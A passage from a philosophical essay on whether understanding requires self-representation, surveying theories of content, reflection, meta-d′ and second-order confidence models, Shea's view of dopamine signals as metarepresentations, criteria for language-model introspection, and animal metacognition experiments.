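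Both theories suggest that metarepresentation cannot be the ultimate source of content. If a state R represents rain and a state M represents R, someone who says that R has content because of M must explain why M is about R. If M is about R because it has the function of indicating R, then R could equally be about rain because it has the function of indicating rain, and M is unnecessary. If R cannot have content without M, the regress that Rosenthal avoids begins again. Similarly, a dashboard light that shows when the fuel sensor has failed is about the sensor only because engineers designed it that way, so it cannot turn the fuel gauge's derived intentionality into original intentionality.

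The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that on such theories a computer could have meaningful states without being aware of them or knowing that they have meaning. It compares these states to a photograph of Alan Turing, which is a picture of Turing even if someone thinks it shows another man. Interpreting the photograph means forming a theory about what it shows, and that theory may be false.

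Some theories also say that a state gets its content from its connections with other states in the same system. A state might represent kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless". Self-representation could contribute a little to this content, since a link between "there is a kiwi" and "I believe there is a kiwi" is one connection among many. But removing that link would leave most of the network in place, and so presumably most of the content.

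Dretske's view has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living woman. The copy walks to the woman's house and says that she believes it is raining. According to Dretske, the copy has no beliefs, because her inner states have no history of selection or learning. For the same reason, she has no thoughts about her own thoughts, though she appears to. People who think she obviously has thoughts will reject the historical requirement, but rejecting it gives them no reason to think that her self-descriptions give her thoughts their content. Dretske also agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, though his theory seems to leave room for artificial systems that acquire the right history by learning.

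These are theories of intentionality, and they imply much less about understanding. A bee's dance can be about nectar even if the bee understands nothing about plants. If the theories are right, they remove one reason to think understanding requires self-representation, namely that understanding requires states with content and only self-representation could supply that content.

### Kornblith's case against reflection

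Even if people can have thoughts with content without reflecting on them, they might still need reflection to turn those thoughts into something better, such as knowledge. Hilary Kornblith argues against this idea in *On Reflection* (2012). By reflection he means thinking about one's own beliefs and reasons from a first-person point of view. Philosophers often recommend it because ordinary belief is unreliable, for example when it results from prejudice or wishful thinking. Kornblith objects that the processes people use to check their beliefs are also psychological and can go wrong in the same ways.

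Reflecting on one's beliefs raises the proportion that are true only if one rejects false beliefs at a higher rate than true ones. Suppose a man has 100 beliefs about geography, of which 70 are true. If he reflects on them and approves them all, he may feel more confident, but the proportion of true beliefs is still 70%. If he approves 63 true beliefs and 27 false ones, it is again 70%. If he approves 63 true beliefs and only 9 false ones, it rises to 87.5%. He is unlikely to do this well if he judges his beliefs by the same misleading cues that produced them.

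Kornblith cites psychological evidence that reflection often fails to help. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. In a later book, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, Kornblith compares some reflective mechanisms to "yes-men" that raise people's confidence without making their beliefs more reliable. But he calls reflection "a mixed bag" that sometimes improves matters and sometimes makes them worse.

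He also argues that a general demand for reflection leads to a regress. Suppose that a belief is justified only if the believer has reflected on it and concluded that she holds it for good reasons. That conclusion is itself a belief, and it can justify the original one only if it is justified too. So she must have reflected on it as well and reached a further conclusion, which must be justified in the same way. Nobody can complete an infinite series of reflections, so nobody would have any justified beliefs.

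The regress refutes the demand for actual reflection, but a weaker demand may survive it. Someone could require only that a believer have good reasons to think her belief is well founded, whether or not she ever forms that thought. A woman who sees her own hand in good light has such reasons and need not consider them. But this requirement offers little support to the view that self-representation is necessary, since she can meet it without representing any of her own states.

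The experiments may also matter less than Kornblith suggests. A shopper may be wrong about why she chose the stockings and still be able to ask whether she has any reason to prefer them now. If she finds none, she can change her mind. The purpose of such reflection is to reach a better belief, rather than to explain accurately how she came to hold the old one. But she does this mostly by examining the stockings, and very little of her reflection is about her own mind.

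Ernest Sosa avoids the regress because he does not require reflection at every level. His reflective knowledge requires a second belief about the first, but that second belief need only be true through the believer's competence, as in animal knowledge, so the series can stop after two steps. A review of Sosa's *Reflective Knowledge* (2009) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the mere ability to defend one's sources would not be enough, because someone who hasn't used that ability is like a person in the dark who could turn on a light but hasn't.

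Sosa's best reply to the worry about fallibility is that reflection involves a competence of its own. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), he imagines a hunter who must choose her shots as well as aim them. She may be skilled enough to hit a distant target even though it was foolish to try. Another hunter, who also judges correctly that the target is within range, deserves more credit. Similarly, a thinker who knows when to trust her memory and when to withhold judgment has achieved more than one who only remembers correctly. She can still be wrong about her memory, but that doesn't show she lacks the competence, because any competence can fail.

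Kornblith (2009), in *Sosa in perspective*, argues that the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge can't serve the purpose Sosa gives it. Perrine (2014), in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, defends Sosa against the charges that reflective knowledge is no better than animal knowledge and is not a separate kind. The hunter example makes it plausible that reflection can be an achievement, but it is less clear that the achievement is a new kind of knowledge, since knowing that a target is within range looks like ordinary knowledge about another subject.

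Part of the disagreement is about what makes a belief valuable. Ambardekar (2024) points out that Kornblith considers only reliability, while John Stuart Mill thought critical reflection was central to "real understanding". A student who has worked through the main objections to a theory probably understands it better, even if she is no more likely to be right about whether it is true. But she could do much of this work by thinking about the theory and the evidence, without thinking about herself.

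### Understanding as ability

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. Model-based accounts identify understanding with something inside the system, such as a representation of how time and distance depend on each other when an object falls. Ability-based accounts identify it with what the system can do. Dretske might add a requirement about the system's history, and Searle might add one about its experience. None of these by itself requires the system to represent its own states.

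Alison Hills gives a detailed ability account in "Understanding Why" (2016). On her view, someone who understands why something is so must be able to follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reason in both directions between the explanation and the fact, in the original case and in similar ones. Someone who understands why Australia built Canberra can explain that Sydney and Melbourne were rivals. She can also work out that another new country with two rival cities might choose a third site for its capital. These abilities concern cities and governments. Giving an explanation takes language, which would exclude animals, but it doesn't obviously take thoughts about one's own thoughts.

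In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) combines the two families. He holds that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate mentally in useful ways. Because the manipulation is only mental, a paralyzed engineer can understand a bridge that she can't touch. But the account raises a difficulty for anyone who denies that self-representation is necessary, because it may seem that a person must represent a representation in order to manipulate it, as someone who rearranges furniture must be able to see it.

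A person can use a map to change her plans without needing to think that it is a map or that it represents the town. Suppose a woman wants to walk from the station to a museum across the river. Her map shows a bridge, which would make the walk nine minutes, and a crossing at a weir, which would make it fourteen. A passer-by tells her that the bridge is closed, so she looks at the map again and sets off for the weir, expecting to arrive five minutes later than planned. She traced the route with her finger on paper, but her thoughts were about the river, the bridge and the time.

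If she leaves the paper map at home and relies on memory, something in her brain must still change the stored route. But a process can change a stored item without representing it as a representation. A navigation program removes a closed road by finding and altering that road's entry. It needs the entry's location in memory, but it doesn't have to represent that the entry stands for a road. The woman's brain might change her route in the same way while she thinks only that the bridge is closed.

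But when she reaches the river and finds no weir, she may have taken a wrong turn, or the map may be out of date. To consider the second possibility, she has to think of the map as a representation of the town that could be wrong. A person who never had such thoughts could use an accurate map very well, but would struggle with a wrong one, and might keep searching for the missing weir.

Imagining something that isn't so is a harder case. On a day when the bridge is open, the woman might wonder what she would do if it closed. She must then change the route in imagination without coming to believe that the bridge is closed, so something in her mind has to keep the imagined town separate from the real one. A simple label on the imagined version could do this by preventing it from guiding where she walks. One could call the label a minimal metarepresentation, since its function is to mark the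 status of another representation. But it wouldn't require her to have the concept of a supposition, and it is far less than Davidson thought thinkers need.

Ability accounts therefore give good reason to doubt that understanding requires rich self-representation, but they are hard to reconcile with Searle's argument. On Hills's account, a room that could pass all her tests in Chinese would understand unless she added a further condition, while Searle designed his example to show that such performance is not enough for understanding. Anyone who relies on both has to explain why the man's success with symbols doesn't count as the relevant ability. One explanation is that he can't use the symbols to deal with actual restaurants.

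### Dennett on competence and comprehension

Dennett takes a position between Davidson's view and the view that self-representation makes no difference. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that comprehension consists of competences and is not a separate ingredient that makes a creature competent. Evolution and learning can build up these competences gradually from parts that comprehend nothing. His models are natural selection, which produces good designs without foresight, and Turing's account of computation, in which a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

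Dennett also distinguishes having a reason from representing one. When a fox approaches a plover's nest, the bird may flutter away as if it had a broken wing, and the fox follows. The bird has a good reason to do this, since it draws the fox away from the chicks, and that reason would explain the behavior even if no bird had ever thought of it. He calls such reasons free-floating rationales. Birds can still act on them more or less cleverly. Carolyn Ristau, who studied piping plovers in the 1980s, reported that they watched whether an intruder was following and adjusted their displays if it was not. A plover that does this comprehends a little more of what it is doing than one that flutters mechanically.

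A ranger who explains the display to visitors represents the reason behind it. She can therefore ask whether the trick would work on a drone, or on a fox that had seen it before. People also represent the reasons for their own actions, which lets them criticize, defend and improve plans together. Dennett considers this a powerful competence and a large part of why human comprehension goes so far beyond that of other animals. But it extends comprehension that already existed in simpler forms, so there is no reason to treat it as the start of understanding.

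Searle would object that adding competences cannot produce understanding if none of them contains any. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English better than French, and French better than German. But he insists that a computer's understanding "is zero", and that a more elaborate program won't change that. Dennett could answer that the same reasoning would rule out understanding in brains, since no single neuron understands English. This answer shows that understanding can arise from parts that lack it, but not that the right kind of program is enough to produce it.

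Dennett combines his graded view of comprehension with the claim that all intentionality, including people's, depends on interpretation. Readers who find that claim hard to believe can still accept the graded view, for example by adopting Dretske's or Millikan's theory of content.

On the graded view, the value of the rating book depends on what the room does with the ratings. The room gains very little if they only add a symbol to each slip. But if a poor rating leads it to go back to the story, ask which customer the question was about, and correct its answer, it has gained abilities that people ordinarily count as part of understanding a story.

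## How to tell representing a state from merely responding to it

A room that rereads the story whenever its rating is low behaves as if it knew its answer might be wrong. But the low rating could simply trigger the rereading, as a rising float shuts off the water in a cistern, without anything in the room being about the answer. We need some way to tell whether one state is about another or only varies with it before we can use a particular animal or program as evidence for or against Davidson or Proust.

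### Declining from first-order evidence alone

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. For example, a subject watches a cloud of dots and judges whether they are moving left or right. On each trial, its visual system produces a single number, x, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 if the dots are moving right or −1 if they are moving left. The subject answers "right" when x is positive and "left" when it is negative. Noise puts x on the wrong side of zero on 16% of trials, so the subject is correct on 84%.

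Now suppose the subject can also decline to answer, and does so whenever x is within 0.5 of zero. Over 1,000 trials, the two policies give these results on average:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 841 | 159 | 0 | 84% |
| Declines if x is within 0.5 of zero | 691 | 67 | 242 | 91% |

The subject chooses well, since it would have been right on only 62% of the trials it declined. It uses only x, which is evidence about the dots, even though anyone watching would be inclined to say that it knows when it doesn't know. The rule for declining doesn't involve the subject, its answer or the chance of a mistake.

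A subject can even get a well-calibrated confidence rating from the same number. If both directions are equally common, the probability that the answer is right is 1/(1 + e^(−2|x|)), where |x| is the distance of x from zero. This is 73% when |x| is 0.5 and 98% when it is 2. A subject with a table of these values could say "I'm 73% sure" without representing its own state. Experiments that let animals opt out of hard questions have the same structure, so opting out at the right times doesn't by itself show that an animal is thinking about its own uncertainty.

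### What meta-d′ measures

Psychologists measure the quality of the evidence behind the answers with a quantity called d′ ("d prime"), which is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Here it is 2. Experimenters can't observe x, so they estimate d′ from the answers:

d′ = z(proportion of rightward trials answered "right") − z(proportion of leftward trials answered "right")

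The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The subject answers "right" on 84% of rightward trials and 16% of leftward ones, so d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2.

Metacognitive sensitivity is harder to measure, because it tends to rise with d′. A person with sharp eyesight gets more values of x that are far from zero, so her confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones better than a short-sighted person's, even if both monitor themselves equally well. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for this. They imagined an ideal subject that bases its answers and its confidence on the same evidence, without losing any information. Meta-d′ is the d′ this ideal subject would need to show the same relation between confidence and accuracy as the real subject. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures how efficiently the real subject's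 confidence uses the evidence behind its answers.

For example, three subjects might all be right 84% of the time and differ only in when they feel confident:

| Subject | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Meta-d′ | Meta-d′ ÷ d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is confident when x is at least 0.5 from zero | 82% | 42% | 2 | 1 |
| Loses some information before rating | 72% | 51% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rates at random | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

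The top subject's rule was only about the dots, yet it gets a perfect ratio of 1, so a high ratio is no evidence of self-representation. A low ratio isn't evidence against it either, since a person may think a lot about her own performance and be mostly wrong. A ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information the answer did not use, which could be either knowledge about oneself or a second look at the dots after pressing the button. Meta-d′ measures how well a subject's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, so researchers need a different kind of test to find out what the confidence is about.

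### Fleming and Daw's second-order model

Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed a way to tell the two apart in *Self-evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017). They worked out how a subject would behave if its confidence came from an inference about its own decision. In their second-order model, the choice depends on one sample of evidence and confidence on another. The two samples may be correlated, but the process that produces confidence has no access to the sample behind the choice. It estimates how likely the choice is to be right from its own sample and from the choice itself.

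Suppose the samples have the same means and standard deviation as before, and their noise is independent. The subject presses "right", but the confidence sample is −1.5. On its own, this sample implies a 5% probability that the dots moved right. But the decision process picks "right" on 84% of rightward trials and 16% of leftward ones, so this choice multiplies the odds of rightward motion by 5.3. The probability rises to 21%, which is the subject's confidence in its answer.

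The second-order subject thinks it has probably just made a mistake. The first-order subject can never think this, because it always picks the direction that x favors, so its confidence never falls below 50%. People do sometimes realize they have pressed the wrong button, which seems to favor the second-order model, but Fleming and Daw also consider a model in which evidence about the dots keeps arriving after the choice. If x is 0.1 when the subject presses the button and −1.5 a moment later, the subject will change its mind without making any inference about its own decision.

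A better test is whether the choice itself affects confidence. In the second-order model the choice is evidence, and in the example it raised the probability of rightward motion from 5% to 21%. Confidence ratings should therefore differ depending on whether people give them before or after choosing, even if they see nothing new in between. The late-evidence model doesn't predict this, because pressing a button adds no evidence about the dots. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is also at most 1 for a simple first-order subject, but it can be higher or lower than 1 for a second-order subject, depending on how good the confidence sample is and how closely it correlates with the sample used for the choice.

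If people pass this test, their confidence draws on information about how reliable their decisions are. That is much closer to representing a first-order process than anything in the original subject. But Fleming and Daw point out that the computation is equivalent to judging another person's performance. A tennis umpire who saw the ball land, and then hears a line judge call it out, can combine the two in the same way. So the model includes an assessment of a decision maker but not the thought that the decision maker is oneself. A sceptic can also argue that the choice is just one more cue about the dots, with a weight of 5.3, and that a weathervane with the same record of accuracy would get the same weight.

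### Shea on reward prediction errors

A skeptic who explains away the second-order model in this way has to say what more a metarepresentation would need. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks it needs surprisingly little. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012), he starts from the common assumption that metarepresentation is especially sophisticated, and argues that reward prediction error signals, which are among the best understood in the brain, are metarepresentational.

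The signals belong to a method of learning that came from computer science, in which a learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward to expect from a situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates a prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose an animal expects 4 drops of juice when it presses a lever, gets 10, and expects nothing afterwards. Then V(s) is 4, r is 10, V(s′) is 0 and δ is 6. The animal then moves its estimate part of the way toward the reward. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, it will expect 4.6 drops on the next press.

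The error can also attach value to something that isn't rewarding in itself. De Font Reaulx describes a mouse that hears a sound and then finds cheese. The sound initially predicts nothing, so the cheese produces a positive error, and after that the sound predicts a reward.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found cells in monkeys' brains that behave like δ. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. They fired in a burst when juice arrived without warning. Once a monkey had learned that a light or a sound preceded the juice, they fired at the cue and did not respond to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due. The cells therefore don't simply respond to reward, since the same juice could produce a burst or no response.

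On Shea's test, a state counts as a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on what another representation represents, and not merely on some other fact about that representation. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post named after his paper, illustrates the test with a price tag. The remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about a representation, but it fails the test because it would be just as true if the tag showed a different price. The remark "That's less than it was last week" passes because its truth depends on the price shown.

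According to Shea, δ is like the second remark. A signal of 6 is correct only if the reward exceeded the animal's estimate by 6, so its correctness depends on what the estimate was. The signal also works as an instruction to raise the estimate in proportion to the error. Shea calls this content nonconceptual, meaning that it can be correct or incorrect even if the animal has no concepts, so he is not claiming that the animal has the concept of an estimate.

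Dopamine signals of this kind occur in humans, other primates and rodents, and perhaps in insects. If Shea is right, a rat that learns which lever gives more juice is metarepresenting all the time. The argument also seems to apply to a short computer program that uses the formula to learn a simple game, provided that the program's estimates are representations.

### Ways to resist Shea's conclusion

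The most natural objection is that δ is about juice. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, insist that a metacognitive process must be about other mental processes as well as above them in a hierarchy. For example, the brain's attention system constantly checks unattended perceptions and memories and promotes any that seem relevant. Carruthers and Williams do not count this as metacognition, because the system assesses the things in the world that the perceptions and memories represent. A critic could likewise read δ as "six drops better than usual".

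This reading fails when the animal's estimate is wrong. Suppose the lever gives 9 drops on average, but the animal expects 4. A reward of 10 is then only one drop better than usual, so on the critic's reading the correct signal would be 1. But the signal is 6, which is the right value because the learning rule needs it to correct the estimate at its normal rate. The 6 is the reward minus the animal's estimate of 4, and nothing outside the animal has the value 4. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, gives this reply some support. It reports that dopamine responses follow errors relative to what the animal believes is happening and when.

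A different objection is that δ is only an instruction. An instruction like "Add 0.6 to the number stored here" can work without describing anything. Shea could reply that the size of the adjustment comes from comparing the estimate with the reward, so a mistake in the comparison is a mistake about the estimate. This is plausible, but the critic can describe the same process entirely in terms of stronger and weaker connections between neurons. The formula doesn't settle which description is better, because that depends on a theory of content. Functional theories like Millikan's support Shea's view, because the signal's past usefulness depended on its matching the gap between estimate and reward.

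In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Carrie Figdor argues that prediction errors, which Figdor calls evaluations, are about something but don't represent it. Beliefs and predictions ought to match the world, but an error signal only registers that two things failed to match. It can be wrong in a different way, by understating or overstating the error. If the true error is 6, Figdor calls a signal of 3 optimistic and a signal of 9 pessimistic. An optimistic signal may lead someone reaching for a cup to correct the movement too little, and a pessimistic one too much.

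Figdor is right that an error signal has a different job from a prediction, but the differences don't show that it isn't a representation. A thermometer can also read too high or too low, by a little or a lot, yet it represents the temperature. Nor does representing a discrepancy require a strange object, as Figdor worries it would. A sentence can be about the gap between two prices, and a scoreboard can show only how many points a team is ahead. Shea's test requires only that δ be correct or incorrect depending on the content of the estimate, and Figdor's optimistic and pessimistic errors seem to meet it.

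Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman cite several lines of evidence that dopamine cells signal errors about sensory events as well as rewards, so the cells may respond when an animal gets a different food from the one it expected, even if it likes both equally. The signal's content would then be broader than Shea supposed, but it would still depend just as much on what the animal expected.

The best way to resist may be to accept Shea's conclusion but deny that it has much to do with self-knowledge. Langland-Hassan's examples of swatting flies and jumping rope count against treating every nonconceptual metarepresentation as metacognition. In an example from Carruthers and Williams, a walker who sees a shadowy shape in the forest and thinks "That might be dangerous" is thinking about a bear, but not thinking of it as a bear. Similarly, δ could be about an estimate without representing it as an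 estimate, that is, as something that belongs to the animal and might be false, in which case Davidson's requirement would still be unmet.

Metarepresentation of Shea's kind is then a poor sign of understanding, because many systems that understand very little would have it. Using self-representation as evidence of understanding requires a stricter criterion.

### Reflective programs and the threshold rule

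*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives one such criterion, for when a language model's report about its internal activity counts as introspection in a strong sense. It requires privileged access, which means that the report depends on something nobody could recover from the input alone. It also requires second-order computation, which means that the report comes from states that represent something about the model's first-order states, such as that the model guessed its answer.

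To represent another process, a process must have content about it. Privileged access isn't enough, because every computation in a language model uses the model's internal activity. When a model classifies a film review as favorable, it uses its own internal states, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. Taking another process's states as input isn't enough either. Each layer of a language model does this with the layer before it, and the second network in the simulations by Cleeremans and colleagues did it with the first.

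Singh and colleagues explain the idea by comparing ordinary computer programs with reflective ones. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. For example, an ordinary program might store the word "Canberra" under the label "capital" and print it when someone asks. A reflective program could also determine that it has an item called "capital", that the item is text, and that it is eight letters long.

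The comparison clarifies the difference between using a state and describing it, but it doesn't match Shea's test. Describing the item as eight letters of text, like the remark about the dot-matrix printer, concerns the form of a representation and not its content. A reflective program could therefore contain many descriptions of its stored items without metarepresenting any of them in Shea's sense. A dopamine signal doesn't describe anything the way a reflective program does, but it may pass his test. "Second-order" can mean that a system has descriptions of its states or that the correctness of one state depends on the content of another, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

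Singh and colleagues contrast real monitoring with a simple rule. Suppose tampering with a model's internal activity makes the activity stronger overall, and the model prints "my activations were altered" whenever that strength passes a threshold. The rule may detect tampering very reliably, and its reports would look the same as those of a system that monitors its own states. But nothing in it needs to represent the activity as the model's own or as altered, just as x did not represent the subject's chances of being wrong. Singh and colleagues conclude that accurate reports can't settle the question, and that researchers need both tests for which the two explanations predict different results and evidence about how the model works inside.

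They don't claim to have a direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They borrow a general constraint from the philosopher William Ramsey, who holds that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable cause would. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but saying it represents the temperature adds little unless the system uses it to stand in for the temperature.

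### Whether separability is a sign of aboutness

Researchers often look for dissociation, where monitoring and first-order performance can change independently. Singh and colleagues treat dissociation as a "signature" of metarepresentation, not part of its definition, because some second-order theories don't specify whether the two processes can vary independently.

Dissociation rules out the simplest first-order explanation. If choices and confidence both come straight from x, any damage to x will harm both. So if an injury makes someone's confidence less accurate but leaves her choices as good as before, her confidence must depend on something besides x. That may just be the step that converts x into a rating, and noise at that step would give a ratio of 0.5 without any representation of the subject's own state.

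The threshold rule is an even clearer counterexample. If an engineer deleted it, the model could no longer report tampering but would do all its other tasks as well as before. The rule therefore dissociates perfectly from first-order processing, yet Singh and colleagues use it as an example of what does not count as monitoring.

It is also not clear that a state must be separable from another state to be about it. A person may say the dots moved left, rate her confidence, rate how good that rating was, and then assess the second rating too. Zheng (2023) mentions evidence that people can do this up to at least the fourth order, and investigates whether judgments about confidence come from a different system than confidence itself. They may come from the same one. It would be surprising if the brain had a separate system for every level, and if a single system handles several levels, its judgments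 differ in what they are about without being separable. Uriah Kriegel's view that awareness of a conscious state is part of that state also allows the awareness to be about the state without being separate from it.

Singh and colleagues suggest three further kinds of evidence that better support a claim about content. First, the state should respond to all the cases its supposed content covers, so a representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Second, other processes should use the state as information about the system's own processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Third, experimenters should be able to separate what the state supposedly represents from the cue that triggers it, for example by tampering with a model without making its activity stronger.

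The subject that watched the dots does badly when experimenters separate the cue from the content in this way. Suppose the subject gets tired, and the standard deviation of x doubles to 2. If it answered every trial, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 69%, so it ought to decline more often. But with its old threshold, it declines on 17% of trials instead of 24%, because noisier evidence is less often close to zero. It is right on only 73% of the trials it answers. Its rule depended on the size of x, which tracked the risk of error only while the noise stayed the same.

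A subject that registered the change and moved its threshold to 2 would decline 62% of trials and be right on 82% of the rest. This would be much better evidence that it had information about its own reliability, especially if nothing on the screen revealed that the evidence had become noisier. It still wouldn't show that the subject had any concept of error, because a tired subject could reach the new threshold just by learning from its mistakes, as *How does metacognition work?* describes.

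Dopamine signals do better on the same three tests. They respond to unexpected juice and to unexpected cues for juice, and the learner uses them to correct its estimates. When experimenters keep the juice the same but change what the animal expects, the response changes too. So the evidence that a rat's brain represents one of its own estimates is stronger than the evidence that the subject watching the dots represented its own uncertainty, although most people would say the subject looked more self-aware.

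## Uncertainty and feeling in animals

Rats and monkeys learn from prediction errors, so they probably metarepresent in Shea's undemanding sense. It is much less clear whether any animal represents that it is uncertain or has forgotten something. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s by letting animals skip hard questions, look for missing information or bet on their answers. If these experiments do not show self-representation, we still have to ask whether lacking it is a reason to doubt that the animals understand or feel anything.

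### Skipping, checking and waiting

In *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin* (1995), J. David Smith and colleagues had a single dolphin press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial. It skipped most often when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz and it could barely hear the difference. On these trials it also slowed down and wavered between the paddles.

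Smith's group gave rhesus monkeys similar tasks, such as judging how densely dots filled a box on a screen. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes a version that tested memory. Two nine-year-old monkeys saw a series of images and then a single image, and answered "there", "not there" or "don't know" to show whether it had been in the series. People who take such tests tend to recognize the first and last images but choose "don't know" for those in the middle, and the monkeys did much the same.

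Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two monkeys' memory for clip-art images. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then chose, before the test began, whether to take a test in which it had to pick that image out of four. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary pellet, which the monkeys liked less. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test. If a monkey knows when it has forgotten, it should decline more often after long waits. It should also do better on chosen tests than on forced ones, because the forced ones include those it would have declined. At least one of the monkeys did both, and its advantage on chosen tests was clearest after long waits.

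In *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote describe their experiment with three rats. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting two to eight seconds. It could then poke its nose into one hole to take a test, in which it had to classify the noise as short or long, or into another hole to decline. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined more often when the noise was of middling length and so harder to classify. They were also less accurate on these noises when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

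Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter tested whether apes would look for information they lacked. They hid food in one of two tubes, sometimes behind a screen that blocked the apes' view, and let three chimpanzees and three orangutans choose one. The apes could first bend down and look through the tubes, and they did this more often when they had not seen where the food went. When they had not seen, they found the food 83% of the time if they looked and 45% of the time if they didn't. A group of eleven chimpanzees showed the same pattern with three tubes, although three of them never looked and others often kept looking after they had found the food. Twelve children of about two and a half also looked more often when they had not seen the food being hidden.

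Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report similar results for bonobos, gorillas and several kinds of monkey. Capuchin monkeys did less well. In one study they looked into transparent tubes whose contents they could already see, and into bent tubes whose contents they could not see by looking. The only study of lemurs found no sign of metacognition, though looking may have been too easy for them. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* reports that four rats did not seek information before they needed it.

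Rats' brains carry signals that vary with how likely a choice is to be right. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (2008), Adam Kepecs and colleagues recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. A rat sniffed a mixture of two odors, went left or right to indicate which was stronger, and waited for a drop of water. During the wait, many neurons fired more if the mixture was close to even, and more still if the rat had chosen wrongly, although it had no feedback yet. When rats could give up waiting and start again, they tended to do so after choices that were likely to be wrong. In 2014, Armin Lak and colleagues reported that when this region was switched off, rats classified odors as well as before, but how long they would wait no longer matched their chance of being right.

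Neurons that responded only to the odors could not have distinguished right choices from wrong ones on the same mixture. But the neurons need not represent the rat's choice as a possible mistake. The rat gets an easy mixture wrong only if noise pushes its impression of the odor past the midpoint, and the impression then usually lands just beyond it. Errors therefore tend to occur when the impression is weak. A signal of that weakness would be about the odor, like the evidence used by the subject that declined to judge the moving dots.

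### Learning what to skip

A dolphin could learn to skip tones near 2,100 hertz because they often led to bad outcomes, in which case it would be responding to the tone rather than to its own uncertainty. Smith and others tried to prevent this kind of learning in monkeys by giving rewards and penalties in a batch after several trials, so the animals could not easily connect an outcome with a particular image. The monkeys still skipped appropriately.

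Researchers also check whether the skill transfers to a new task. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) used several such tests to address whether monkeys had learned to decline in response to an outside cue. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes monkeys that had learned to decline hard judgments about the length of an arc, then got the same option in a test of which of two images had come first. They used it sensibly, although they could not have learned from the arcs which sequences they would remember. Subias and colleagues also mention a monkey that continued to decline the right tests when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain.

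These controls are good evidence against learned responses to particular stimuli, but Crystal and Foote point out that they do not rule out another simple explanation, which Smith and colleagues modeled in 2008. Declining sometimes earns a reward, so it may have a small appeal that is the same for every stimulus. The appeal of each answer falls as the stimulus becomes less like the clearest examples of that answer, and the animal chooses whichever response has the most appeal.

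Suppose that noises run from 0 (clearly short) to 10 (clearly long), that the appeal of "short" is 1 at 0 and halves every two units, and that "long" works the same way from the other end. Declining always has an appeal of 0.2. At 2, "short" has an appeal of 0.5, much higher than the alternatives, so the animal chooses it. At 5, both answers have an appeal of about 0.18, so the animal declines. If the impression a noise makes varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the animal declines 17% of the noises at 4. It is right on 89% of those it accepts, compared with 84% if it has to answer them all. At 2, it almost never declines or makes a mistake. The model therefore produces both patterns that psychologists had looked for, without any representation of the animal's own state.

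Crystal and Foote accept this explanation of their own rats, and think it also covers Hampton's monkeys, with the fading of a memory in place of the length of the noise. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw the test images, so its appeal must have depended on how well they remembered. The explanation therefore does less damage than it might seem to Hampton's conclusion that the monkeys detect whether a memory is absent. On both accounts, the strength of the memory guides the choice, and the dispute is mainly over whether to call this metacognition.

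Carruthers and Williams say that a monkey's choice about whether to take a memory test is not metacognition. Under Carruthers's rule of taking the test if an image comes to mind, the monkey needs to have a memory but not to monitor it. They argue that acting differently depending on whether one remembers is just part of having a memory.

### Judging before and after the test

An animal might also skip a question because no answer attracts it much. A monkey that sees four images and has no strong urge to touch any of them may press the skip button by default. Researchers can exclude this explanation by offering the choice to skip before the test images appear, as Hampton did. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* reports that six monkeys judged their memories accurately both before and during tests. They did best during tests of familiarity,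 where seeing the images again could help them.

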